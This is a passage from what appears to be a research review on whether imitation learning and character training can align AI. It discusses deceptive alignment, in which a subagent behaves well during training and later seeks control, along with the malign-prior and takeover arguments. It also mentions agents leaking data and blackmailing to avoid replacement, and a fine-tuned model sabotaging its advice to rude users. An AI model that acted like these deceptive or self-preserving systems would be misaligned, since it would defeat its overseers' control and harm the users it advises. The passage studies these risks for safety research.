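The second premise gives better support. Extinction would kill a tyrant's own family and leave him nobody to rule, so even a person who wanted total power would have reasons to avoid it. But nobody has been in that position, so this is a judgment about human psychology. "Very few" people is also more than none. If one person in ten million wanted everyone to die, a base model that portrayed people in their true proportions would portray such a person about 100 times in a billion conversations. These people do little harm today mainly because they lack the means.

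### Good on average

The fourth premise depends on what "well" means. Log loss measures the average fit over the training situations, so it can be low even if the imitator makes a rare, disastrous error. Suppose an imitator matches humans exactly except in one prediction out of a billion, where it gives the human's action a probability of one in a billion. The loss on that prediction is about 20.7, which raises the average by only 0.00000002, too little for any developer to notice.

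A single random error is unlikely to end the world. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of skilful acts that fit together, which unrelated mistakes don't produce. The danger would come from errors that serve a common purpose, and most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are attempts to explain how an imitator could come to make them.

### Many copies at high speed

Cohen and Hutter compare the imitator with one human. But *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post that favours imitation, points out that developers could run a faithful simulation of a person faster as technology advances. The post counts this as a benefit, because it could provide an effectively superhuman safety researcher. Ten thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do a million years of work in one year.

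Many copies of one person could together do what no single person can, even if each copy did exactly what the original would do. A test that compared single acts would miss this danger. Such a group is more like an army or a government than a person, and some armies and governments have wiped out whole peoples. The copies would also share the original's blind spots, so fewer of them would object to a bad plan than in a group of different people.

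The second premise still offers some protection, since a million copies of someone horrified by extinction start out equally horrified. It is uncertain whether they would stay that way. No human has spent a century working with copies of herself, so this is another situation the records don't cover.

### Is perfect planning easier to learn than human planning?

David Krueger gave a reason to expect errors with a purpose in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). In Cohen and Hutter's version, the argument is:

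1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will therefore find that the simplest description of some human actions is that they achieve X optimally.
3. In similar situations, it will pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X typically involves taking control of humanity first, so that all resources can go towards X.

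Krueger's own version is milder. He expects a system trained on human decisions to learn roughly, but not exactly, the process behind them, which includes planning. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, and the imitator might learn the same kind of planning without the limit.

Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. No human has ever acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world to guarantee a result. Even a person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would do so. They think the argument seems plausible only because the meaning of "competent" shifts from sensible, human-looking effort to seizing every available resource.

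The third step fails, they say, because a predictor has to fit the whole data set. A theory that people act like people except in situations A, B and C, where they act optimally for X, Y and Z, would be cumbersome. Developers could avoid this problem only by training on optimal actions alone, which people can't reliably recognise.

Evidence can quickly outweigh a preference for simpler rules. Suppose the manager plans two weeks ahead, and a rule for planning without a limit is 10 bits shorter than a rule that includes the two-week limit. If each extra bit halves a rule's starting probability, the unlimited rule starts out about 1,000 times more probable. Suppose also that in some of her records, the two-week rule gives her actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited rule gives it 0.45. Each such record doubles the odds in favour of the two-week rule. After 10 of them, the rules are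 about equally probable, and after 30, the two-week rule is about a million times more probable.

The rebuttal works only where the rules predict different actions. An imitator that plans ten years ahead when the manager plans five might match almost everything in her calendar. The rebuttal is therefore much stronger against a planner that aims to take over the world than against one that is slightly too ambitious. Krueger himself allowed that such small mistakes might be harmless.

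Neural networks also don't compare every possible rule as this calculation does. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits that people put on their planning, which would make it riskier partway through training. A related worry is that training might settle on an explanation that is close to the right one but still wrong. Cohen and Hutter reply that if a small change leads to a better explanation, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

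### Attention, reasoning and stories

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting well requires decisions about what to think about, and that those decisions need a goal, in this case accurate prediction. Since most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity, he concluded that whatever directs the predictor's attention will seek that control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this goal is extremely short-term. They also argue that the part directing attention has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest account of its choices is that their effects end when that computation ends. An account in which its choices also change things on Earth is more complicated, and nothing in its experience supports it. Hardware might allow a computation to have such outside effects, but engineers work hard to prevent them, and a part that isn't aware of them has no reason to look for them.

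In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that an imitator of human reasoning must be able to work out means to an end, and that such planning would lead to controlling humans as the best means. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator needs to plan only as humans do, which is fairly well but a bit lazily. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator predicts a person who is ordering computers by email. A planning part inside it may work out which emails she would send, but working them out doesn't send them. If developers connect the imitator's output to an email account, the plan it carries out is still the one she would have made.

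A third argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, who considers its events possible but unlikely. In the story, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody sets up the story deliberately. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write. Human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so their stories describe the takeover only in outline. This is a good reply to the worry about extinction, but a character can still do harm with ordinary human skills, as the email agents did when they leaked data to avoid replacement.

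### A part that imitates only during training

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019. Cohen and Hutter point out that their examples concern RL agents, so the version for imitators is an adaptation:

1. Developers train a neural network to imitate humans by adjusting its weights whenever its predictions are off.
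2. One network that would fit the records simulates what the human would do and outputs that.
3. Another contains a subagent, a part with a goal of its own, that controls the output.
4. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect its weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
5. During training, it therefore outputs what a human would do, so that training leaves its weights and its goal alone.
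6. The two networks fit the records equally well, so training might produce either one.
7. After training, the subagent uses its outputs to pursue its own goal, which may involve taking control of humanity.

The sixth step is only that training might produce the second network. Cohen and Hutter say Hubinger and colleagues never argued that this was the more likely result.

Cohen and Hutter's first reply is about the beliefs in the fourth step. A subagent survives training only if it helps the network predict. To do that, it needs to know how its choices affect the network's computation, which ends before the next change to the weights. It doesn't need to believe that it will still exist afterwards. It also never observes the network changing the outside world. They add that the physical facts don't determine which part of the world a subagent should count as itself, and that existing planning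 programs work without any such idea.

Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. The network must contain some part that works out what the human would do. During training, the subagent's only job is to approve that part's answer, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed "yes", or reuse its weights for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this by behaving cleverly, because it can only approve or refuse, and refusing would make the predictions worse.

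Suppose the imitating part gives the human's action a probability of 0.9, and the subagent passes this on with a strength $g$ between 0 and 1. The network's loss is then $-\ln(0.9g)$. If $g$ depends on an internal score $z$ through the usual formula $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, each training step raises $z$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{d}{dz}\bigl[-\ln(0.9g)\bigr] = 1-g.$$

The push is 0.1 when $g$ is 0.9, and one millionth when $g$ is 0.999999. Log loss therefore trains the subagent to approve, but hardly affects it once it approves every time. At least in this example, something else has to remove the subagent.

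Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 0.01% per step, a weight that nothing else maintains will shrink to less than 0.01% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Training would then favor a simple mechanism that always output "yes" over a subagent that needed many weights to produce the same answer.

The case is harder if the subagent uses the same weights as the imitating part, because prediction then keeps those weights in place. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify artists from audio and subjects from pictures. If developers stop training it on audio, its ability to identify artists will fade as the shared weights adapt to pictures. They expect a subagent's goals to fade in the same way, but admit that the argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. Experiments would be needed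 to show how quickly an unused ability fades and whether it fades completely.

### Models that have read about their own training

Cohen and Hutter's first reply seems weaker for language models. The text used to train these models includes explanations of how developers train, release and test them. A model has to represent some of these facts to predict that text, so it doesn't have to learn them from the effects of its own outputs on the world.

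Cohen and Hutter give a partial answer in their discussion of attention. They say that any good predictor of humans must represent the outside world, but that a subagent can know about the world without knowing which events in it are its own actions. To choose between actions, it also needs to know what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. A complete description of Earth, even one that covers every AI company, leaves out this information.

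Language models may make the connection fairly easily. The model that answered in German as Pangolin, for example, had connected a written description to its own outputs. Developers also tell finished assistants which model they are. Inferring that "this model's outputs reach users after training" then seems to be only a small step.

Training on human text gives a language model the facts in the fourth step but doesn't reward it for planning around them. When a base model predicts a recipe, for example, it has to predict what the cook would write next, and knowing about its own future doesn't help. The first reply is therefore right if it means that imitation gives a subagent no reason to care about the world after training, but wrong if it means that the model can't learn that such a world exists. We can't tell from this argument whether real models contain anything like this subagent.

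Training that isn't imitation can change this, because RL can reward a model for planning around the effects of its actions.

### When the data might come from somewhere else

Paul Christiano's argument from 2016 is the strangest of the six. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. The method is called Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly bring it up when they try to explain how modern deep learning works. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

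$$M(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit after 0101, the predictor compares $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$. Short programs count for most, and it doesn't matter how long they take to run.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu applies this to predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and her surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and finds her in it. The second program may be shorter than the first because the universe began in a simpler state. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

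Xu compares the third program to a loophole in an invented programming language. The language is like Python, except that programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is to type one command this way and have it run ordinary Python code inside quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program for making a prediction might work by simulating a world whose inhabitants have aims of their own.

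Cohen and Hutter restate Christiano's argument roughly as follows:

1. To imitate humans is to predict what they would do.
2. Good prediction in a complex world requires taking many models of the world seriously, and then favouring those that fit the data so far.
3. In some of these models, the data comes from intelligent beings elsewhere, who are broadcasting it in case a predictor is simulating them.
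4. The beings might do this because it is cheap and gives them influence. If they match the data for long enough, the predictor will trust them, and they can then insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests.
5. "Intelligent beings pursue their interests" is a simple idea, so the predictor should give these models considerable weight.
6. It will then output the mistake as if a human had made it.

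The program describes only a simple world, in which life evolves and eventually works out the plan, so the beings' plan doesn't make the program longer. Xu guesses that such a world takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to describe, and that the data behind an important decision contains at least a million bytes.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of how imitation could be manipulated. People ask a predictor what somebody would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and then act on the answer. Beings who controlled the prediction could choose that answer.

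Cohen and Hutter dispute the claim that the beings' hypothesis is simple. The beings don't know which data to broadcast, so they have to pick at random from worlds where predictions are important and can be exploited. But a predictor could use that same random choice directly and leave the beings out. The hypothesis "this data comes from a random important world" should be shorter than "beings exist who are broadcasting data from a random important world". If the beings added 100 bits, their hypothesis would get only about $10^{-30}$ as much weight. Both hypotheses also have to specify where on Earth the data comes from, so the beings' hypothesis saves no bits there. And if the beings' hypothesis really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

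Christiano replied in the discussion under Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2021) that reading the bits from one particular camera on Earth also takes a complicated program. Beings who understood the physics of their world could send signals through channels that are easier to read, and could use many of them at once. They could also make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would penalize their hypothesis by about 7 bits.

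Cohen answered that the beings can't find out how the outside program reads their world. In one example, 80 relevant instructions have three possibilities each, which makes $3^{80}$ combinations, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess the right one. Christiano replied that most of those combinations output garbage and can be ignored. Neither persuaded the other, and the dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

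Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical, took Christiano's side more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it allows for the possibility that its data could come from the inside of a star. It therefore needs bits to specify an inhabited planet, whereas beings who want to influence decisions would look only at inhabited planets anyway. But Wyeth also listed many obstacles: the beings' universe must be simple and produce life fairly early, and its inhabitants must care about other universes and have enormous computing power. He guessed that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

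No one can run Solomonoff induction, because it would need unlimited computation. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* objects that beings inside its programs couldn't run it either, so it is unclear how they would study its users. A commenter replied that they might understand the predictor well enough to influence it without running it. The limit on computation is probably more important for a real neural network, which doesn't have enough computing power to simulate a universe for every word it predicts.

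One point from the debate does apply to ordinary imitators. Solomonoff induction has a total excess loss no greater than the length in bits of the best program for the data. If that program is 10,000 bits long, this limit allows more than 300 errors in which the predictor gives the truth a probability of one in a billion, since each adds about 30 bits of loss. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a commenter pointed out that a part of the predictor with its own goals could stay well within such a limit and choose when to make its errors.

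### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deals with this problem by asking the human for help. It keeps a list of possible models of her and weights each by how well it has predicted her choices. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the human choose.

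For example, suppose the manager's software has three models of how she answers a clashing invitation, and the second is the true one.

| Model | Weight | Decline | New time | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second (true) | 0.295 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A model belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, only the first two models belong. The minimum probabilities are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the software asks the manager 10% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the third model belongs too, so the minimum is 0.1 for each action and the software asks 70% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but takes more of her time.

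This rule protects against a treacherous model even if that model has most of the weight. Suppose a model with 98% of the weight has matched the manager perfectly so far but now predicts that she will email the company's passwords to a stranger. A predictor that averaged its models would give this action a probability of about 0.98. The asking imitator gives it a probability of zero as long as the true model is in the leading set, because the manager would never do it. The leading models have no predicted action in common, so the software asks her.

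As long as the true model stays in the leading set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would. The human may also choose that action when asked, so if the chance of asking is $\theta$, the action's overall probability is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be if the human always acted. In the example with $\alpha = 0.01$, mistaken acceptances rise from 10% to 11%. These factors multiply over many steps. A particular sequence of 100 actions could become up to 13,800 times as likely if $\theta$ stayed at 0.1, but only up to about 1.1 times as likely if it stayed at 0.001.

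The imitator must therefore need to ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens, with the limit

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true model's weight at the start. They also proved that the chance of the true model ever leaving the leading set is at most $\alpha/w$. From these results they showed that if an event is extremely unlikely when the human acts throughout, a similar event is also unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike most earlier theory on imitation, this doesn't assume that the task restarts after a failure. A company can't restart its relationship with a client, and humanity couldn't restart after extinction.

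The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a travel agency with three fussy clients. For each request, the human decided at random whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, using probabilities that suited the client. The imitator started with about half a million models of the human, and a client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching his tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three eighths of the steps, so the human handled roughly 4% of the requests.

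### What the guarantee assumes

The proven limit is far weaker than this result. The simulation had 17 possible actions and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. If all the models started out equally likely, the formula allows the sum of $\theta^3$ to reach about $2\times10^{50}$, whereas 487 questions imply a sum of at most about 487. With the same numbers, the guarantee about unlikely events is informative only for events whose probability under the human has more than 20 quintillion zeros after the decimal point, which in practice are things she would never do. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

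Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true model of the human is on the list, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. The same assumption failed for imitators without the demonstrator's memory. If the true model isn't on the list, the leading models may all predict something that the human would never do, and the imitator won't ask the human. Cohen and colleagues hope that a close enough approximation to the true model would also keep bad events rare, but they haven't proved it.

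Developers also need to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. The stronger results require the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. A client who is friendlier to the manager than to her software would violate this condition. The guarantee compares the imitator only with the human, so it doesn't rule out bad things the manager would do herself.

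The largest practical obstacle is computation. If the list contains every program that runs reasonably fast, a computer could follow the rule in principle, but it would have to check an astronomical number of programs at each step. A developer could instead train several neural networks and have the imitator ask the human when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which using disagreement this way, along with other signals, made an imitator more robust. But networks with similar designs and the same training data may make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the human would agree. The human must also be available when the imitator asks, which is easier to arrange for a travel agency than for a service that answers millions of people at once.

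## Copying an ideal that exists only as a description

Developers can ask the manager what she would have done with an invitation, or give a teacher model the same question as its student, but they can't question a character who has never existed. Suppose a junior colleague asks for an hour on the birthday of the manager's son. The manager has described an ideal assistant that protects her family's time and is generous to junior colleagues, so either accepting or declining would fit her description. She can choose between them, but if she had never thought about such a case, she is deciding what the character is like rather than reporting it.

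A character that exists only as a description also leaves no records to learn from, so another model, instructed to play the character, usually invents the demonstrations. The trained system then copies that model's performance, including any misreadings of the description, rather than the ideal itself.

In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert distinguishes two ways developers use such descriptions. Anthropic's original constitution, from 2022, was a list of principles that a model used during training to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the final behaviour was whatever this process produced. OpenAI's Model Spec instead states the behaviour that training is supposed to produce, so readers can compare it with how the model actually behaves. Lambert thinks the approaches are converging. In late 2025, a researcher extracted long passages of an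 unannounced "soul document" from a Claude model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the text. The episode shows that a model can learn a description word for word, though this does not guarantee that it will behave like the character described.

### Turning ten sentences into a character

Companies publish few details of how they do this. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version, with all its code and data. It works as follows:

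1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. A humorous character, for example, is not afraid to tease people gently, provided it stays respectful.
2. They write several user requests that would bring out each statement, and a language model expands these into a longer list. They add a set of general requests.
3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers the requests in character. The student model answers the same requests without seeing the constitution.
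4. Training makes the student favour the teacher's answers over its own.
5. The student, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections about itself and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all 12,000.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which differs from behavioural cloning because it also trains the student away from something. If $y^+$ is the teacher's answer to request $x$, $y^-$ is the student's own, and $\pi_0$ is the student before training, the loss is

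$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 10 and lowers that of the student's old answer by 10, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. They also added a small ordinary log loss term on the teacher's answers.

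In step 5 the student learns from examples it wrote itself. A Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a detail that no constitution contained. Maiya and colleagues want such additions because they fill in a character that ten sentences only outline. But if a model invents a value, those ten sentences may not be enough to show whether the value fits the character.

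The researchers trained eleven characters into each of three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In one test, the original model answered a request out of character, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." A classifier predicted the intended character from the second answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 on models that had stopped at step 4 and 0.95 on those that had completed step 5. The other two models showed similar gains.

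In another test, a model was told to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge model inferred its choice. Across about 150 traits, the three original models had rather different preferences, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on a constitution for a loving character, the correlation rose to 0.87. The models also chose traits opposed to a constitution less often after training, although the constitutions listed only traits to encourage.

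This is good evidence that training produced a stable character, but weaker evidence that it produced the character the constitution describes. All three students had the same teacher, so they would have converged on its interpretation of a loving assistant even if that interpretation was wrong. GLM 4.5 Air also judged their traits, and it might well rate the same error as correct. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters. They also adjusted the wording of their constitutions after testing early models, which is sensible engineering but means that some of the match between text and model came from changing the text.

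### Four moral theories and a narrow set of examples

No constitution covers every case, so much depends on how far training on a few cases generalizes. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They first trained Mistral-7B to help with anything, after which more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They wrote four constitutions, three of them based on moral theories that judge acts by their consequences (consequentialism), by duties (deontology) or by the character they express (virtue ethics). The fourth described an assistant subordinate to human authority.

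A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite unsafe answers. Mistral then trained on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. Even the least successful narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original on a general safety test, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

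Under all four constitutions, a model should refuse to help with a bomb, so a general tendency to refuse could explain that result. The researchers therefore asked each model whether it would endorse each of 360 statements about ethics. A model could score up to four points for agreeing with its own theory more than with the others, and up to another four for agreeing with that theory more than the other models did.

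| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Scores run from 2 to 8, and random rankings would average 5. By this measure the subordinate constitution did no better than chance, although the researchers attribute the broad model's low score mainly to hedged answers. The perfect score for virtue ethics is weaker evidence that training worked, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics. The clearest evidence comes from the consequentialist and deontological models, which moved in opposite directions.

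The best constitution also depended on the training examples. The virtue model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues call an ideal's ability to spread "projectability", Goodman's term for what "green" has and "grue" lacks. They suspect that an ideal spreads poorly if human writing contains no robust version of the character, but four constitutions are too few to establish this. If they are right, the new kind of character that developers most want to describe may also be the hardest for a model to extend.

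Agreeing with statements is also a limited test of character. In the trading experiment, the two charter models endorsed the charter about equally, but only one usually followed it.

### Accounts of good and bad AIs

Developers usually train a model on a constitution only after training it on a great deal of text about AI, much of it alarming. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this earlier text affects a model's behaviour. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

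Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. For each question drawn from articles, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations, but they generated none for the questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
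| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model that read about bad AIs may have been choosing at random. The good accounts had a much larger effect. That effect also appears on the textbook questions, so remembering the right answers can't fully explain it. But those questions have the same two-choice form and cover the same sorts of risk.

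All the models then went through the same post-training, without RL. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on accounts of good AIs. The model trained on accounts of bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The good accounts worked almost as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. These accounts lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points and did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each model only once.

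OpenAI's follow-up used some of the same documents to train copies of a model the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about good AIs, another on about the same amount about bad AIs, and a third on neither. The good and bad accounts had different effects only on questions close to the documents. More surprisingly, on every test in ordinary conversation, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on documents about bad AIs did best on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on documents about good AIs did best on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On agent tasks, neither kind of document made much difference.

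If a model only imitated the AIs it read about, accounts of bad ones should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, which may help the model learn good behaviour faster in later training. This would also explain Tice and colleagues' odd result with bad accounts. On this reading, the documents teach the model to tell good behaviour from bad, and something else determines which it adopts. A less welcome possibility, which OpenAI did not test, is that models familiar with such stories recognise when they are being tested.

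### A character that is there from the beginning

In these documents a narrator describes what some AI did, whereas *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses comments written in the first person by the desired character. A generator model, guided by a constitution, read the first part of a web document and wrote a comment as that character. After a post that mocks a disabled neighbour, for instance, the character might say why it objects and cite an article about dignity. A special marker introduced each comment. The researchers inserted comments into about 10% of documents, split evenly by token count between harmful and harmless ones. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

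They compared adding comments throughout training with adding the same comments only at the end. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, having comments from the start gave a 19-percentage-point advantage in making safer choices in moral dilemmas. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage was about 4 points. On hard questions about the constitution, the advantage was 14 points for the larger model and 7 for the smaller. Adding comments only at the end was enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

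Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked nearly as well, which seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' results. This is possibly because Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched many of their test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' training never targeted the moral dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model particular answers but not to change its general priorities. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

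The narrator's point of view mattered too. In the smaller model, comments in the third person improved adherence to the constitution little more than ordinary training did. Most of the benefit on the dilemmas also failed to appear when the post-training examples used ordinary answers instead of answers in the character's style. Minder and colleagues call the link between the early character and the finished Assistant "persona binding".

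To check that the early comments had their own effect, the researchers removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model trained without the comments then never cited the article, while the model trained on comments throughout pre-training still cited such articles at about 21% of its usual rate. It had therefore learned them in pre-training and applied them as the Assistant.

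Other characters take shape early as well. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo-3-7B's internal activity for directions that make the model more evil, flattering, rude or funny. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still push the finished assistant towards the trait. The direction for evil was among the early ones, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Developers usually introduce a constitution much later than this, when the model can already draw on villainous characters.

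### Stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that AI assistants can pick up traits from stories that contain no AI. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 5,900 of them, both are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Each training example was a request for a story, followed by the story.

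The finished model then talked to simulated users about twelve situations that were not in the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% without any fine-tuning and 0.9% after fine-tuning on 6,000 harmless stories. In one conversation, the model advised caution about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after an insult it recommended bypassing the breaker.

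The researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Kimi-K2.6, and the rate again rose with the share of sabotage stories. Kimi sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the stories. It seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and back down, which is closer to flattery than revenge.

Traits can also carry over when no character acts on them. In a second experiment, the advisers gave equally good help with spreadsheets and with emotional troubles, and only the narration of their body language hinted at which they enjoyed. Kimi later had to choose between the two kinds of task. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which advisers liked them, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which advisers disliked them. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which appeared in none of the stories.

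### Whom the Assistant resembles

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers gave two kinds of character different harmless quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. Kimi trained on 4,000 stories for each kind of character. The researchers then swapped the quirks and repeated the training, in case one quirk was easier to learn. The table shows how often the Assistant adopted each character's quirk, with similar results for two other comparisons.

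| Characters compared | Quirk of the first | Quirk of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive advisers | about 50% | about 10% |
| Person giving help and person asking for it | about 30% | about 20% |
| Advisers from elite and non-elite universities | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The Assistant adopted the quirk of the characters it resembled. The researchers call this the affinity effect. The model had also learned the other characters' quirks, and it switched to the dismissive characters' quirk when a system prompt told it to be dismissive. A base model trained on the stories behaved in much the same way.

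The university result, from GPT-4.1, is the strangest. The researchers left a blank for the university's name in each story and filled it in on a sweatshirt or a cup, so the two sets of advisers differed only in their university. The name could even shift GPT-4.1's opinions. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for people alive today, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free answers. When the two groups swapped positions, it did so in 21.1%.

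The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as more like a Yale graduate than a Wichita State graduate. This is plausible, but the only evidence for the resemblance here is the copying it is supposed to explain. The model may just give more weight to prestigious people, but the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether a model adopted its claims.

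*Story Imprinting* may also conflict with the persona selection model, on which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If an assistant writes a story about a spiteful adviser because a user asked for one, that is evidence only that it writes stories on request. Yet the Assistant became spiteful under the same conditions as the adviser. Many of the quirks also match no character that pre-training could have supplied, since few people do things like discuss bees in response to a prohibition. The researchers suggest instead that the model learns what behavior follows a certain internal state, and that writing a helpful adviser in a story and answering as the Assistant in a chat put it in similar states.

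A defender of the persona selection model could accept much of this. Perhaps the stories changed the language model's idea of helpful people in general, and the Assistant changed because it is one of them. The Assistant would still be a character drawn from human ones, but developers could no longer predict the effect of an example by asking what sort of assistant would produce it.

Because of the affinity effect, an exemplar's influence depends not only on the chosen text but also on what the model already associates with the Assistant. Developers did not fully specify these associations and may not know what they are. A thousand stories about a saintly hermit might have less effect than a hundred about a courteous consultant. Removing stories about evil machines, as Tice and colleagues did for one model, would leave in stories about polite human experts who quietly take revenge. Making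 the good character an AI doesn't seem to help much either. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people did.

Developers could at least measure the problem by giving each type of character in a set of stories a harmless quirk before training, then checking whose quirk the trained model shows. They could also use Minder and colleagues' special marker, which labels the text meant to belong to the Assistant.

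These experiments used concentrated doses of artificial stories. Simple quirks persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary conversations, but the affinity effect in the base model was much weaker in a mixture closer to real pre-training text. So it is unclear how much the novels in a real training set matter.

### For and against writing the ideal down

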